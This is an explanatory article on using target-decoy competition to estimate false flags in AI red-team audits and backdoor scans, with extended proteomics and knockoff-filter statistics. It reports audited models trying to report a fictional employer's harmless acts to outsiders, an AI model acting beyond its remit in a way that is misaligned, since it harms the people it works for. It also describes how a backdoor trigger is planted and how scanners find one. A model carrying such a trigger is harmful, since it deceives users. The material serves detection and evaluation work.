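# Target-decoy competition for estimating false flags in AI red-teaming and backdoor scans

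## False flags in audits and scans of AI models

AI developers and model-hosting platforms use automated tools to look for hidden faults in AI models. The two most relevant kinds are audits, which test how a model behaves, and scans, which search a model for a planted backdoor. Each tool returns a list of suspected problems, called flags. A flag is false when the behaviour or backdoor it reports is not there. Target-decoy competition is a statistical method for estimating what proportion of the flags are false. Researchers first developed it for identifying proteins, and its use on AI models is new.

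### What an audit does

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In an automated red-team audit, language models attack another language model, the audited model. Anthropic released an open-source tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher gives Petri seed instructions, which are ordinary-language descriptions of a scenario or behaviour to test. For each seed, an auditor model makes a plan, then converses with the audited model over many turns. It can play the user, invent tools and the results they return, or roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and people read the most worrying transcripts. Anthropic's pilot ran 111 seeds on 14 models, or at least 1,554 conversations. Petri has since passed to Meridian Labs, a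 non-profit, and Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Other audits divide the work slightly differently. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a scoring rubric for each adversarial goal, such as getting the audited model to produce malware. A second model learns by reinforcement to write attacks that succeed under that rubric. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the auditor takes over partway through a recorded session of a coding agent. The judge looks for one narrow behaviour and ignores anything that went wrong before the takeover.

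A false flag can arise when a judge misreads a transcript, or when the judge reads it correctly but the user still ends up with a false belief about the model. In its pilot, Anthropic found models that tried to report their (fictional) employer's wrongdoing to outsiders, sometimes when the "wrongdoing" was as harmless as dumping clean water into the ocean. The scores depended heavily on the set-up. GPT-5 scored about 0.25 in the original scenario and under 0.05 once the researchers removed the instructions that gave it freedom to act. A single transcript shows what a model did in that scenario, but cannot establish whether the model tends to blow the whistle.

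### What a backdoor scan does

A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes a model produce a certain output or action (the payload) when a certain input (the trigger) appears. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a simple case, in which researchers train a small model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. On a fraction of the training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front and train the model to agree with the user instead. A working backdoor takes effect on nearly every prompt that contains the phrase. On all other prompts the model's accuracy stays at about 0.88, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor.

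A scanner has to find the trigger without knowing what it is or what it does. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built at Microsoft that works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing the very training examples that planted the backdoor.
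2. It looks for strings that recur across these outputs.
3. It cuts the strings into candidate triggers and scores each one on how it changes the model's internal attention, the randomness of its output and its usual answers. The ten best candidates go forward.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of ordinary questions and measures how far the similarity among the answers shifts, since a fixed payload makes all the answers alike. If the best candidate passes a threshold of 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

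The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. BAIT, another scanner, first reconstructs the likely payload. In the tests that *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes, BAIT flags a model when its best score exceeds 0.9.

Both scanners search through many candidates and judge the model by the one that scores highest. The highest of many scores will be fairly high even in a clean model, so a threshold that would be strict for a single candidate can be lax for the best of many.

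### What one flag can be

In step 4 above, each flag applies to a whole model. A scanner could instead flag model-trigger pairs, so that one model could produce ten flags. The choice affects what counts as an error. Bullwinkel and colleagues found one backdoored model in which the reconstructed trigger looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. A flag on that model is true, but a flag on the model-trigger pair is true only if the definition accepts any phrase that activates the backdoor.

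In an audit, the flag may be a claimed pattern of behaviour. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a pattern, which relates a class of inputs to a class of outputs, from a set of striking examples. They express each pattern through a null hypothesis, which states that the behaviour is absent. For example, one null hypothesis is that the model, when asked to summarise a famous novel, writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time. The flag is false if that statement is true. This gives the flag a definite truth value, which "the model is verbose" lacks. People still dispute where to set such thresholds, but an error rate can't be defined until someone has set them.

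### Three error rates

Suppose a tool reports $R$ flags in one run and $V$ of them are false. The false-flag share is

$$\text{false-flag share} = \frac{V}{\max(R,\,1)}.$$

The maximum in the denominator only ensures that an empty list has a share of zero. Statisticians call this share the false discovery proportion. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is its average over repeated runs of the same procedure. The false positive rate has a different denominator, because it is the fraction of clean models, or of absent behaviours, that the tool flags.

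These can differ widely. In an invented example, 20 of 10,000 models have a backdoor. A scanner catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the clean models.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Clean | about 100 | about 9,880 | 9,980 |

The false positive rate, from the bottom row, is 100 out of 9,980, or 1%. The false-flag share, from the first column, is 100 out of 118, or about 85%. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 1% false positive rate to a customer who then finds that about five in six flags are wrong.

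Backdoors are rare in this example, and that accounts for the whole gap. If a fraction $\pi$ of models have a backdoor, and the scanner catches a fraction $s$ of those and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the rest, the expected share is roughly

$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f+\pi s}.$$

If half of the 10,000 models were backdoored, the same scanner would report 4,500 true flags and 50 false ones, so about 1% of its flags would be false. Test collections often have a similar proportion of backdoored models; in the TrojAI tests of BAIT it was about half. If only 20 of the 10,000 models had a backdoor, the scanner could raise at most two false flags to keep the false share at 10%, which is a false positive rate of 0.02%. Small tests cannot establish a rate that low. The Microsoft scanner made no errors on 13 clean models, which rules out only false positive rates above about 21% (at 95% confidence).

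The false-flag share in a single run can also differ from the FDR, though less in long lists than in short ones. In the example, the number of false flags would vary from run to run between about 80 and 120, but the share would stay between roughly 82% and 87%. Suppose instead that a procedure returns only a few flags per run, and that they are all true in nine runs out of ten and all false in the tenth. Its FDR is 10%, but the share in any single run is either 0% or 100%. An FDR guarantee applies to the procedure, while someone with only one list may want to know the share in that list.

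### How many flags are false in practice

The best-known figure comes from Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models. Many models there come as pickle files, a Python format that can run code as the file loads, and Hugging Face scans these files for dangerous operations. The software-security company JFrog (2025) reported that more than 96% of the models this scanning marked "unsafe" were false positives. In the terms above, 96% is a false-flag share, not a false positive rate. Many of the errors occurred because the scanner flagged getattr, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name, without checking how it was used. An attacker can use getattr to reach a dangerous command, but common image-recognition models use it to find their own components.

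JFrog had a reason to prefer a high number, because it sells a competing scanner and the post announced that scanner's arrival on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page gives no rate but says that code found in model files "is not always malicious".

Later academic work supports this. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the pickle files in them "unsafe", and manual inspection found all 21 benign. The share of false flags was therefore 100%, but the sample favours a high share, because every repository had more than 1,000 downloads a month and malicious uploads seldom become that popular. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) put the share at 84% for an earlier tool that watches what a model does while it loads. Both papers also present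 their own scanners, so all of these figures come from people with a competing tool. Still, the claim about the 21 files is fairly easy to check, because the files are named and anyone can open a pickle file and read what it executes.

Ali and Case also estimate how common malicious files are. Among 105,000 models newly uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026, they found 41, or about one in 2,600. (JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) counts 495 malicious models on the platform, which gained 1.4 million new models in 2025.) When malicious files are that rare, even a very good scanner's flags can be mostly false. DITTO, the scanner from Qin and colleagues, wrongly flagged 0.7% of benign files in their benchmark and caught all 92 malicious ones, so about 7% of its flags were false. Suppose that pickle files make up 9.3% of the spring uploads, which is the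 proportion of popular repositories that contain them, and that all 41 malicious models are pickle files. At its benchmark error rates, DITTO would raise about 68 false flags and 41 true ones, so 62% of its flags would be false. The calculation is rough, but the share rises only because malicious files are a smaller proportion of the files scanned.

None of these numbers measures learned backdoors like the "Quartz ledger" one. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates the two threats: malicious code in a model's files is ordinary malware, whereas a learned backdoor sits in the weights, the large tables of numbers that training produces. The JFrog figure shows that a widely used scanner can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, but it is not an estimate for scanners of weights or audits of behaviour. There is some direct evidence on behaviour, from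 Madras and colleagues, who measured FDRs between 0.4 and 0.95 for several searches driven by language models.

### Estimating the share without checking every flag

Scans produce too many flags to check each one by hand. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 Hugging Face models as of April 2025. At ten minutes a model, one person would need more than four years of full-time work to check them. (Protect AI, another scanner vendor, flags code that can execute, whatever its purpose, so it would not call every harmless flag false.) Flags on a model's weights are even harder to check, because if a suspected trigger does nothing on a hundred prompts, the backdoor may be absent or may need a slightly different phrase. The practical question is therefore whether one can estimate the share of false flags without checking them all.

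One proposed way to estimate the number of false flags is to use decoys, which are candidates built to be false, such as a made-up phrase of the same length and style as a suspected trigger. The tool scores decoys and real candidates in the same way, and in the standard procedure each real candidate competes with its own decoy. If decoys and false candidates score equally well, the number of high-scoring decoys can be used to estimate the number of high-scoring false candidates. In the 10,000-model example, a suitable set of decoys would give an estimate of about 100 false flags among the 118, but would not identify them. The estimate is less reliable the less the decoys resemble the tool's real mistakes.

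Some researchers prefer formal tests on fresh samples to decoys. Madras and colleagues query the audited model again for each claimed behaviour and keep the claim only if the new outputs support it strongly enough to hold the FDR below a chosen level. This method requires claims precise enough to test and a budget for the extra queries. Others prefer to measure a tool's errors directly by running it on models of known status, some with a backdoor that the testers planted and some without. The testers can then count the errors, and the results should carry over to real use if the planted backdoors and clean models resemble those the tool will encounter.

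## How target-decoy competition counts errors

Target-decoy competition comes from proteomics, the large-scale study of the proteins in cells and tissues. Whole proteins are hard to separate and measure, so laboratories cut them into short chains of amino acids called peptides. A mass spectrometer weighs the peptides, breaks them into fragments and records the fragments' masses. Each record is called a spectrum, and a half-hour run yields about 18,000. A program called a search engine compares each spectrum with database peptides of about the right mass and reports the best match.

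The search engine reports the best-fitting peptide for each spectrum even when none is right, as when the spectrum comes from a contaminant or from a peptide missing from the database. In most experiments only 20% to 40% of the matches are plausible, according to *False discovery rates in spectral identification*. A high score makes a match more credible, but doesn't show how many of the matches above that score are wrong. Backdoor scanners have a similar problem with their highest-scoring candidates.

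### Building the decoys

*Target-decoy search strategy for increased confidence in large-scale protein identifications* (Elias and Gygi, 2007) describes a way to count wrong matches between spectra and peptides by searching the spectra against false peptides as well as real ones. The false peptides, called decoys, are real sequences that have been reversed or shuffled. They contain the same amino acids as real peptides but should not occur in the sample, so any match to a decoy is wrong. *Query Mix-Max Method for FDR Estimation Supported by Entrapment Queries* (Madej and Lam, 2025) calls the method "perhaps the most popular" in the field.

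How a sequence is reversed matters. *Comparison of false-discovery rates of various decoy databases* uses the made-up protein AGCKDEFR, in which each letter stands for an amino acid. Trypsin, the enzyme laboratories use to cut proteins, cuts after K and R, so this protein yields the peptides AGCK and DEFR. Reversing the whole protein gives RFEDKCGA, which trypsin would cut into R, FEDK and CGA. None of these has the same mass as AGCK or DEFR. Since the search engine considers only peptides of about the right mass for each spectrum, a real peptide and its decoy would seldom compete for the same one. Reversing each peptide separately and leaving the K and R in place gives CGAK and FEDR, which have the same masses as the originals. Lin, See and colleagues (2023), in *Target-decoy false discovery rate estimation using Crema*, require the target and decoy databases to have the same size and the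 same distribution of masses. They add that several common ways of making decoys do not keep the sizes equal.

### The procedure

The procedure has five steps:

1. For each spectrum, find the best match among the real peptides (the target) and the best match among the decoys, using the same scoring function for both.
2. Keep whichever scores higher and discard the other. Break ties at random.
3. Rank all the winners by score.
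4. For a given score threshold, count the target wins $T$ and the decoy wins $D$ at or above it.
5. Estimate the false discovery rate among the target wins as

$$\widehat{\text{FDR}} = \frac{1+D}{T}.$$

To keep the FDR within a chosen limit, such as 10%, one uses the lowest threshold at which the estimated FDR is within that limit. The final list contains the target wins above that threshold and excludes the decoys.

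In an invented run, the counts might look like this:

| Score threshold | Target wins $T$ | Decoy wins $D$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 | 0 | 5.6% |
| 35 | 30 | 2 | 10.0% |
| 30 | 41 | 4 | 12.2% |
| 25 | 60 | 5 | 10.0% |
| 20 | 71 | 9 | 14.1% |

At a threshold of 25 there are 60 target wins and 5 decoy wins, so the estimate is (5 + 1)/60, or 10%, which means about six of the 60 matches are false. The estimate rises above 10% at a threshold of 30, then falls back to 10% at 25 because lowering the threshold adds 19 target wins and only one decoy win. The rule allows this rise, and at a level of 10% it chooses 25, the lowest threshold where the estimate is no more than 10%.

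Elias and Gygi originally used the formula $2D/(T+D)$, which in this example gives 10/65, or about 15%. It estimates the share of errors in the combined list of targets and decoys, counting each decoy win once for itself and once for the false target win it represents. People rarely want decoys in their results, so the formula for targets alone is more useful.

When a decoy scores exactly as well as a real peptide, many programs count the real peptide as the winner. Etourneau and Burger (2022) point out in *Challenging targets or describing mismatches* that this breaks the symmetry between targets and decoys on which the method depends.

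### Why decoy wins count false target wins

Suppose the right peptide for a spectrum is missing from the database. The best target match and the best decoy match are then both wrong. If the decoys resemble real peptides closely enough, each match is equally likely to score higher.

Luo, Ebadi and colleagues (2022) state the equal-chance assumption in full in *Competition-based control of the false discovery proportion*. A null is a target that is in fact false. Even given the winning score in every pair and the winner of every pair whose target is true, each null must be equally likely to have won or lost, independently of the other nulls.

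Suppose that $N$ null pairs have a winning score above a given threshold, and that the false target won $V$ of them. $V$ then has the same distribution as the number of heads in $N$ fair coin flips, and so does the number of decoy wins, $N-V$. We can therefore estimate $V$, which we cannot observe, by counting the decoy wins. Five decoy wins above the threshold suggest about ten null pairs there, and hence about five false target wins. The formula gives six, for a reason explained below.

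True targets can bias the estimate only upward. If a true target loses to its decoy, $D$ goes up by one while the number of false target wins stays the same. Strong true targets seldom lose, so the effect is usually small.

The argument doesn't require a theory of how wrong matches score or a prior guess at how many there are. Scores also don't have to be comparable between spectra, because each target competes only with a decoy for its own spectrum.

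The estimate is reliable only if target and decoy are equally likely to win a null pair at high scores, where the list is drawn up. A decoy set could win half of all null pairs and still lose most of the high-scoring ones, which would make the estimate too low. Danilova, Voronkova and colleagues (2022), in *Bias in False Discovery Rate Estimation in Mass-Spectrometry-Based Peptide Identification*, argue that even popular methods often violate this assumption. A constant bias is easy to correct if its size is known, though in practice it seldom is. Sun and Fu (2022), in *Local False Discovery Rate Estimation with Competition-Based Procedures for Variable Selection*, multiply the decoy count by $(1-r)/r$, where $r$ is the probability that the decoy wins a null pair. With $r=0.4$, each decoy win would stand for 1.5 false target wins.

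The coin flips must also be independent. They are not when many spectra come from the same peptide, because if one spectrum gets a wrong match, the others are likely to get the same one. The usual remedy is to keep only the best-scoring match for each peptide and count peptides instead of spectra.

Finally, no step before the count may treat targets and decoys differently. Lin and colleagues warn that information about which candidates are decoys can leak into earlier steps, for example when a machine-learning program re-ranks the matches, and that such leaks are sometimes hard to detect. They also describe a mistake made after the count, in which a laboratory controls the FDR at 1% over a whole list and then quotes 1% for the subset that interests it, even though that subset may contain most of the errors.

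### Why the formula adds 1

Without the added 1, the estimate would be $D/T$, which laboratories used for many years. He, Fu and colleagues (2015) proved in *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy for false discovery rate* that, for a threshold fixed in advance, $D/T$ does not on average fall below the true FDR. But people normally choose the threshold after seeing the data, because the estimate there looks low. This favours thresholds that unusually few decoys happen to pass.

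He and colleagues use an extreme case to show the harm of leaving out the added 1. Suppose that every match is wrong, perhaps because someone loaded the wrong database, and that the laboratory wants an FDR of 1%. The best-scoring winner is a target with probability one half. When it is, a threshold at that score gives $D=0$ and $T=1$, so $D/T$ is zero and the laboratory reports at least one match, all of them false. The FDR is therefore at least 50%, although the laboratory wanted 1%. With the added 1, the estimate at that threshold is 1/1, or 100%, so the laboratory does not report the match.

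Counting the null pairs from the top of the ranked list also shows why the right number to add is 1. Among these pairs, at least one false target win comes before the first decoy win with probability 1/2, at least two with probability 1/4, at least three with probability 1/8, and so on. The average number of false target wins before the first decoy win is the sum of these probabilities, which is just under 1. The same average holds for each later stretch between decoy wins. The rule always ends its list just before a decoy win or at the very end of the ranking, since adding more target wins could only lower the estimate. A list with $D$ decoy wins therefore contains $D+1$ stretches, each with about one false target win. In the example, five decoy wins divide the list into six stretches, which gives the six false matches.

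The correction hardly matters in long lists. With 6,000 target wins and 500 decoy wins, the estimate is 8.35% with the added 1 and 8.33% without it. In a short list with 60 target wins and 5 decoy wins, the corrected estimate is 10%, compared with 8.3% without the correction. Even with no decoy wins, the corrected estimate is $1/T$, so a list needs at least 10 target wins to reach the 10% level and at least 100 to reach the 1% level. This is a serious limit when there are few flags.

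*Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Competition* (Rajchert and Keich, 2022) shows that, at the usual levels, adding a constant smaller than 1 cannot give longer lists without losing the guarantee of FDR control. At 10%, a rule that adds a constant $c$ requires $T \ge 10D + 10c$. Since $T$ is a whole number, any $c$ above 0.9 and up to 1 gives exactly the same list. A constant of 0.9 or less can give a longer list, but Rajchert and Keich construct a case in which the FDR then exceeds 10%, using a ranking made of repeated blocks of eight true targets followed by three nulls. The same holds at 1%, 5% and 20%. In simulations at the 5% level, adding 0.95 already seemed to fail with about 300 pairs. Real data are unlikely to fall into such blocks, so a smaller constant might do no harm in practice, but FDR control would no longer be guaranteed.

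### From an estimate to a guarantee

With the added 1, the procedure keeps the FDR at or below the chosen level $\alpha$ if the equal-chance assumption holds. He et al. proved this for peptides. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2015) proves it in a more general setting, with an argument short enough to give here.

Let $V$ be the number of false target wins above the chosen threshold, and $D_0$ the number of decoy wins there that come from null pairs. Since $D_0$ is at most $D$, the false share of the list satisfies

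$$\frac{V}{T} \;=\; \frac{1+D}{T}\cdot\frac{V}{1+D} \;\le\; \alpha\cdot\frac{V}{1+D_0}.$$

The rule chooses the threshold so that the first factor is at most $\alpha$. We still need to show that $V/(1+D_0)$ is at most 1 on average, even though the threshold depends on the data.

Start with the threshold at the bottom, so that all $n$ null pairs are above it. $V$ is then the number of heads in $n$ fair flips, and a short calculation with binomial coefficients gives an average ratio of $1-2^{-n}$, which is below 1. Now raise the threshold so that the pairs drop out one at a time. Suppose that 4 false target wins and 3 null decoy wins remain, so the ratio is 4/(1+3), or 1. The next null pair to drop out is a target win with probability 4/7, which would leave a ratio of 3/4, and a decoy win with probability 3/7, which would leave 4/3. The average of the two outcomes is

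$$\frac{4}{7}\cdot\frac{3}{4}+\frac{3}{7}\cdot\frac{4}{3}=1,$$

the same as before. This works for any numbers, except that when no decoy wins remain the ratio can only fall. Probabilists call such a quantity a supermartingale. By a standard result, the optional stopping theorem, nobody can raise its average by deciding when to stop on the basis of what has happened so far. The rule stops at the first threshold, coming from below, at which the estimate is low enough. The average ratio is therefore still at most 1 when the rule stops, and the FDR is at most $\alpha$.

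The guarantee applies to the average over many runs. Luo and colleagues ran the procedure 900 times at the 5% level on spectra from a controlled mixture of known proteins, which let them identify the false matches. The false share averaged 4.7%, but in some runs it was well above 5%. If a list ends just before its sixth decoy win, the coin flips alone give the number of false target wins a mean of six and a standard deviation of about 3.5. The true number in the example could therefore easily be three or nine.

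Luo and colleagues offer a stricter rule for people who want to limit the false share of a single list. It compares the decoy count at each rank with a limit calculated from the binomial distribution, and keeps the false share below a chosen level with, say, 95% confidence. The rule needs longer lists. To claim with 95% confidence that at most 10% of a list is false, one needs at least 40 winners with no decoys among them.

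### The knockoff filter

Barber and Candès arrived at the same rule while working on a different problem, how to find which of many variables are relevant to an outcome. In one of their examples, the variables are mutations in HIV and the outcome is how well the virus resists a drug. Each row of the data is a sample of the virus, and each column records whether the sample has a certain mutation. Most mutations have no effect on resistance. A variable is a null if it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other variables provide.

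The knockoff filter gives each variable $X_j$ a synthetic copy $\tilde X_j$, its knockoff, and fits one regression to the originals and the copies together. This yields an importance score $Z_j$ for the variable and $\tilde Z_j$ for its knockoff. In the main version the regression is the lasso, which penalises large coefficients. Under a heavy penalty every variable stays out of the model, and as the penalty falls they enter one after another. The score is the penalty at which a variable first enters, so important variables get high scores. The two scores combine into one statistic:

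$$W_j=\max(Z_j,\tilde Z_j)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(Z_j-\tilde Z_j).$$

The size of $W_j$ is the winning score, and its sign records the winner: positive if the variable beat its knockoff, negative if it lost. For a chosen FDR level $q$, the filter selects every variable with $W_j$ at or above the threshold

$$\tau=\min\left\{t>0:\ \frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\max(\#\{j:W_j\ge t\},\,1)}\le q\right\}.$$

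The denominator, $T$, is the number of original variables that won with a score of at least $t$. In the numerator, $D$ is the number of knockoffs that did so. The formula is again $(1+D)/T$.

Other statistics would also work, such as the plain difference $Z_j-\tilde Z_j$, as long as they have the sign-flip property. Swapping variable $j$ with its knockoff in the data must change the sign of $W_j$ and leave every other $W$ unchanged. Some natural choices lack this property, such as the increase in a trained model's error when one variable is replaced by its knockoff. Swapping a different variable with its knockoff changes the model's inputs, and so changes the statistic. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, give this as a reason the filter is hard to use with black-box models.

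Suppose that a null variable and its knockoff are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the joint distribution of all the data unchanged. By the sign-flip property, the swap turns $W_j$ into $-W_j$, so the two have the same distribution, and the variable is as likely to beat its knockoff as to lose to it. Since this holds for any set of nulls at once, their signs are independent fair coin flips, whatever the sizes of the $W$s.

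Luo and colleagues note that target-decoy competition relies on exactly this assumption, so the same theorem covers both methods. For knockoffs, the equal-chance assumption follows mathematically from how the copies are built, but in proteomics it is a belief about how reversed sequences score, which researchers can test but not derive.

### What one must know to build a knockoff

A simple way to make a false copy of a variable is to shuffle its column, so that each sample gets another sample's value. Shuffling all the columns in the same way produces copies that look like good decoys, because they have the same values as the originals and the same correlations with one another, but no connection with the outcome.

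Barber and Candès tested shuffled copies on simulated data with 300 samples and 100 variables. Every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.3, and 30 of the variables affected the outcome. Over 1,000 trials at a nominal level of 20%, the shuffled copies gave an FDR of 45.61%, while proper knockoffs gave 12.29%. The shuffled copies fail because shuffling removes their correlation with the original variables. A null variable still correlates with the 30 that affect the outcome, so the regression attributes some of their effect to it. The regression doesn't do this for the shuffled copy, so the copy loses to the null variable too often. The error rate was more than twice the nominal level even though all the copies were false and each looked realistic on its own.

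A knockoff must therefore have the same correlation with every other variable as the original has:

$$\operatorname{corr}(\tilde X_j, X_k)=\operatorname{corr}(X_j,X_k)\quad\text{for all } k\neq j.$$

A knockoff's correlation with its original variable can vary within limits, and should be as low as possible. If the two were nearly identical, even an important variable would beat its knockoff only about half the time, and the filter would find nothing.

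Matching correlations is enough in the setting of the 2015 paper, where the outcome depends linearly on the variables, the noise is normally distributed, and there are at least as many samples as variables (twice as many for the basic construction). *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) removes these restrictions with model-X knockoffs. The outcome can depend on the variables in any way, even an unknown one, but the method requires knowing the joint distribution of the variables. The knockoffs must be built without looking at the outcome, and swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of originals and knockoffs unchanged.

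This requirement is demanding but sometimes realistic. Candès and colleagues mention experiments in which the researchers set the variables themselves, and fields such as genetics that have a lot of data on the variables without the outcome. Their simulations suggest that a good estimate of the distribution can be enough. Ten years later, Reyero Lobo and colleagues still describe sampling knockoffs as challenging and say that this raises doubts about the guarantee in finite samples.

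Amino acid sequences do not obviously meet the requirement. Etourneau and Burger note that shuffling a sequence does not guarantee exchangeability, and that proteomics has no consensus on the best way to make decoys. The theory of knockoffs therefore proves that the counting rule is right if a false match is equally likely to go to a target or a decoy, but not that a given set of decoys meets this condition.

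### Pooled decoys and separate searches

Decoys can also be used without competition, by pooling all their scores and treating them as a sample of the scores that false targets get. If 1% of the decoys score above 30, about 1% of the false targets should as well. Etourneau and Burger distinguish decoys that challenge the targets from decoys that describe the mismatches. In the second approach, decoys are not paired with particular targets, and no target drops out for losing to a decoy.

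In proteomics this means searching the two databases separately and keeping both results for every spectrum. Keich, Kertesz-Farkas and Noble (2015), in *Improved False Discovery Rate Estimation Procedure for Shotgun Proteomics*, compare the approaches on a small example with five spectra. Four have a target match above the threshold and three have a decoy match above it. In a competition, three targets and two decoys win. They leave out the added 1, so the estimate is 2/3 for the competition and 3/4 for the separate searches. The competition also loses one high-scoring target, the peptide PSHPGAK, because its decoy happened to score even higher. With a different shuffle, PSHPGAK might have stayed on the list and another peptide might have been lost, so the list depends partly on chance. Reversed decoys give the same list every time, but that list still depends on how those particular decoys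 happen to score.

Separate searches avoid that loss, but their errors are harder to count correctly. The simple estimate divides the number of decoys above the threshold by the number of targets above it. This is too high, because every spectrum contributes a decoy score, even when its target match is right. A common correction multiplies the estimate by $\pi_0$, the proportion of spectra whose true peptide is missing from the database. Keich and colleagues show that the corrected estimate is too low, because it leaves out the errors that occur when the true peptide is in the database but a wrong one outscores it, as sometimes happens. In their simulations, the true peptide was missing from the database for half the spectra, but about 52% of the target matches were wrong.

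Their solution, the mix-max procedure, estimates the two kinds of error separately and adds them up:

$$\widehat{\text{FDR}}=\frac{\hat\pi_0\,D_s+(1-\hat\pi_0)\sum_{z_j>t}\hat F(z_j)}{T_s}.$$

Here $D_s$ and $T_s$ are the numbers of decoys and targets that score above the threshold $t$ in the separate searches, the $z_j$ are the decoy scores, and $\hat F(z)$ is the estimated probability that the correct peptide scores no higher than $z$. The first term counts errors on spectra with no correct peptide in the database. The second counts errors on the remaining spectra, where a wrong peptide must score above both the threshold and the correct peptide.

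Suppose that 400 targets and 80 decoys score above the threshold, that $\hat\pi_0$ is 0.5, and that $\hat F$ averages 0.25 over those 80 decoy scores. The simple estimate is 80/400, or 20%. Multiplying that by $\hat\pi_0$ gives 10%. The mix-max estimate is (40 + 10)/400, or 12.5%.

All the pooled methods need a stronger assumption than competition does. The scores must be calibrated, so that a score of 30 is equally hard to reach by chance on every spectrum. In an invented example without calibration, 1% of wrong matches score above 30 on 500 clear spectra, and 9% do on 500 noisy ones. The right answer is in the database for 400 of the clear spectra and none of the noisy ones. Among the 600 spectra without a right answer, about 46 wrong matches will score above 30 (1 from the clear spectra and 45 from the noisy ones). In the pool, 50 of the 1,000 decoys (5%) score above 30, so the pooled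 estimate is 5% of 600, or 30 errors. It misses about a third of the errors because clear spectra supply half of the decoy scores but are only a sixth of the spectra without a right answer. Competition avoids this problem by comparing each false match with a decoy match to the same spectrum.

Researchers still disagree about whether pooling or competition is better. Etourneau and Burger prefer pooling for peptides because they found competition considerably less stable and doubt that decoys satisfy the equal-chance assumption. That second doubt applies to pooling too, because decoys that score lower than real mistakes would also distort a pooled estimate. The choice depends mainly on whether the scores are well calibrated. If they are, pooling loses fewer true targets, but competition is safer when the scale of the scores differs between candidates in unmeasured ways.

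### Several decoys for each target

One can reduce the luck of the draw by giving each target several decoys. Emery, Hasam and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple competition-based FDR control for peptide detection*, developed a general method for this. In its simplest version, a target wins only if it scores higher than all $d$ of its decoys. A null then wins with probability $1/(d+1)$ and loses with probability $d/(d+1)$, so there are on average $d$ decoy wins for each false target win. The estimate becomes

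$$\widehat{\text{FDR}}=\frac{1+D}{d\,T}.$$

With three decoys per target, 60 target wins and 17 decoy wins give an estimate of (17 + 1)/(3 × 60) = 18/180, or 10%. The added 1 also raises the estimate less than it does with one decoy per target, so the shortest possible list at the 10% level falls from ten target wins to four.

A true target now has to outscore more decoys, and a moderately strong one may fail. Emery and colleagues therefore also let a target win if it ranks near the top of its group, and count it as a loss only if it ranks near the bottom. They ignore targets in between. At strict FDR levels, their approach found up to 50% more peptides than methods that use a single decoy. The guarantee holds if the scores of each null and its decoys are drawn independently from the same distribution, so that the null is equally likely to take any rank among them, and if the procedure sets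 the winning scores suitably. Every extra decoy has to be scored, so a search with three decoys per target takes twice as much computation as a search with one.

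## The case for decoys in model audits and backdoor scans

Most methods for controlling the FDR need a p-value for each candidate, which is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the null is true. Computing it requires knowing how nulls score, and auditors of AI models seldom know this. A judge may give a transcript 8 out of 10 for deception, but no theory predicts how often an honest model would get an 8 after an auditor has spent 30 turns trying to make it look deceptive. Auditors can get around this by testing each claim on fresh samples, as Madras and colleagues do. Target-decoy competition needs only a decoy that is as likely to get the 8 as a false target is.

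He, Li and colleagues (2018) give this argument a mathematical basis in *Null-free False Discovery Rate Control Using Decoy Permutations for Multiple Testing*. They study comparisons between two groups, such as the activity of thousands of genes in patients and in healthy people. To make a decoy for a gene, they shuffle which samples count as patients and recompute its score. They prove that the FDR stays within the chosen level for any score that measures a difference between the groups, if the tests are independent. In their simulations, this held even with one shuffle per gene, although a single shuffle reveals almost nothing about how nulls score in general.

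Decoys can also go through the whole audit, from the search to the final score, so they capture errors that build up along the way. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless transcripts as deceptive, and the auditor makes 50 attempts for each seed and submits the worst-looking transcript. If the judge's errors are independent, it wrongly marks at least one of 50 harmless transcripts with probability $1-0.98^{50}$, or 64%. Checking the judge alone would show only the 2% error rate. A decoy that goes through the same 50 attempts and the same judge would get a wrong mark as often as a false target does, so counting the marked decoys would give an estimate of the 64% rate.

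The method also needs no human labels and no collection of models with known backdoors. It measures errors on the models being tested, whereas a false positive rate from a benchmark may not apply to them. All these advantages depend on the equal-chance assumption, so the hard part is building decoys that satisfy it.

As of December 2026, no published red-teaming tool or backdoor scanner appears to use paired competition or the knockoff filter. At least three ways to do so can be derived from the theory, each with a different null, but nobody appears to have tested them.

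### A decoy trigger in the same model

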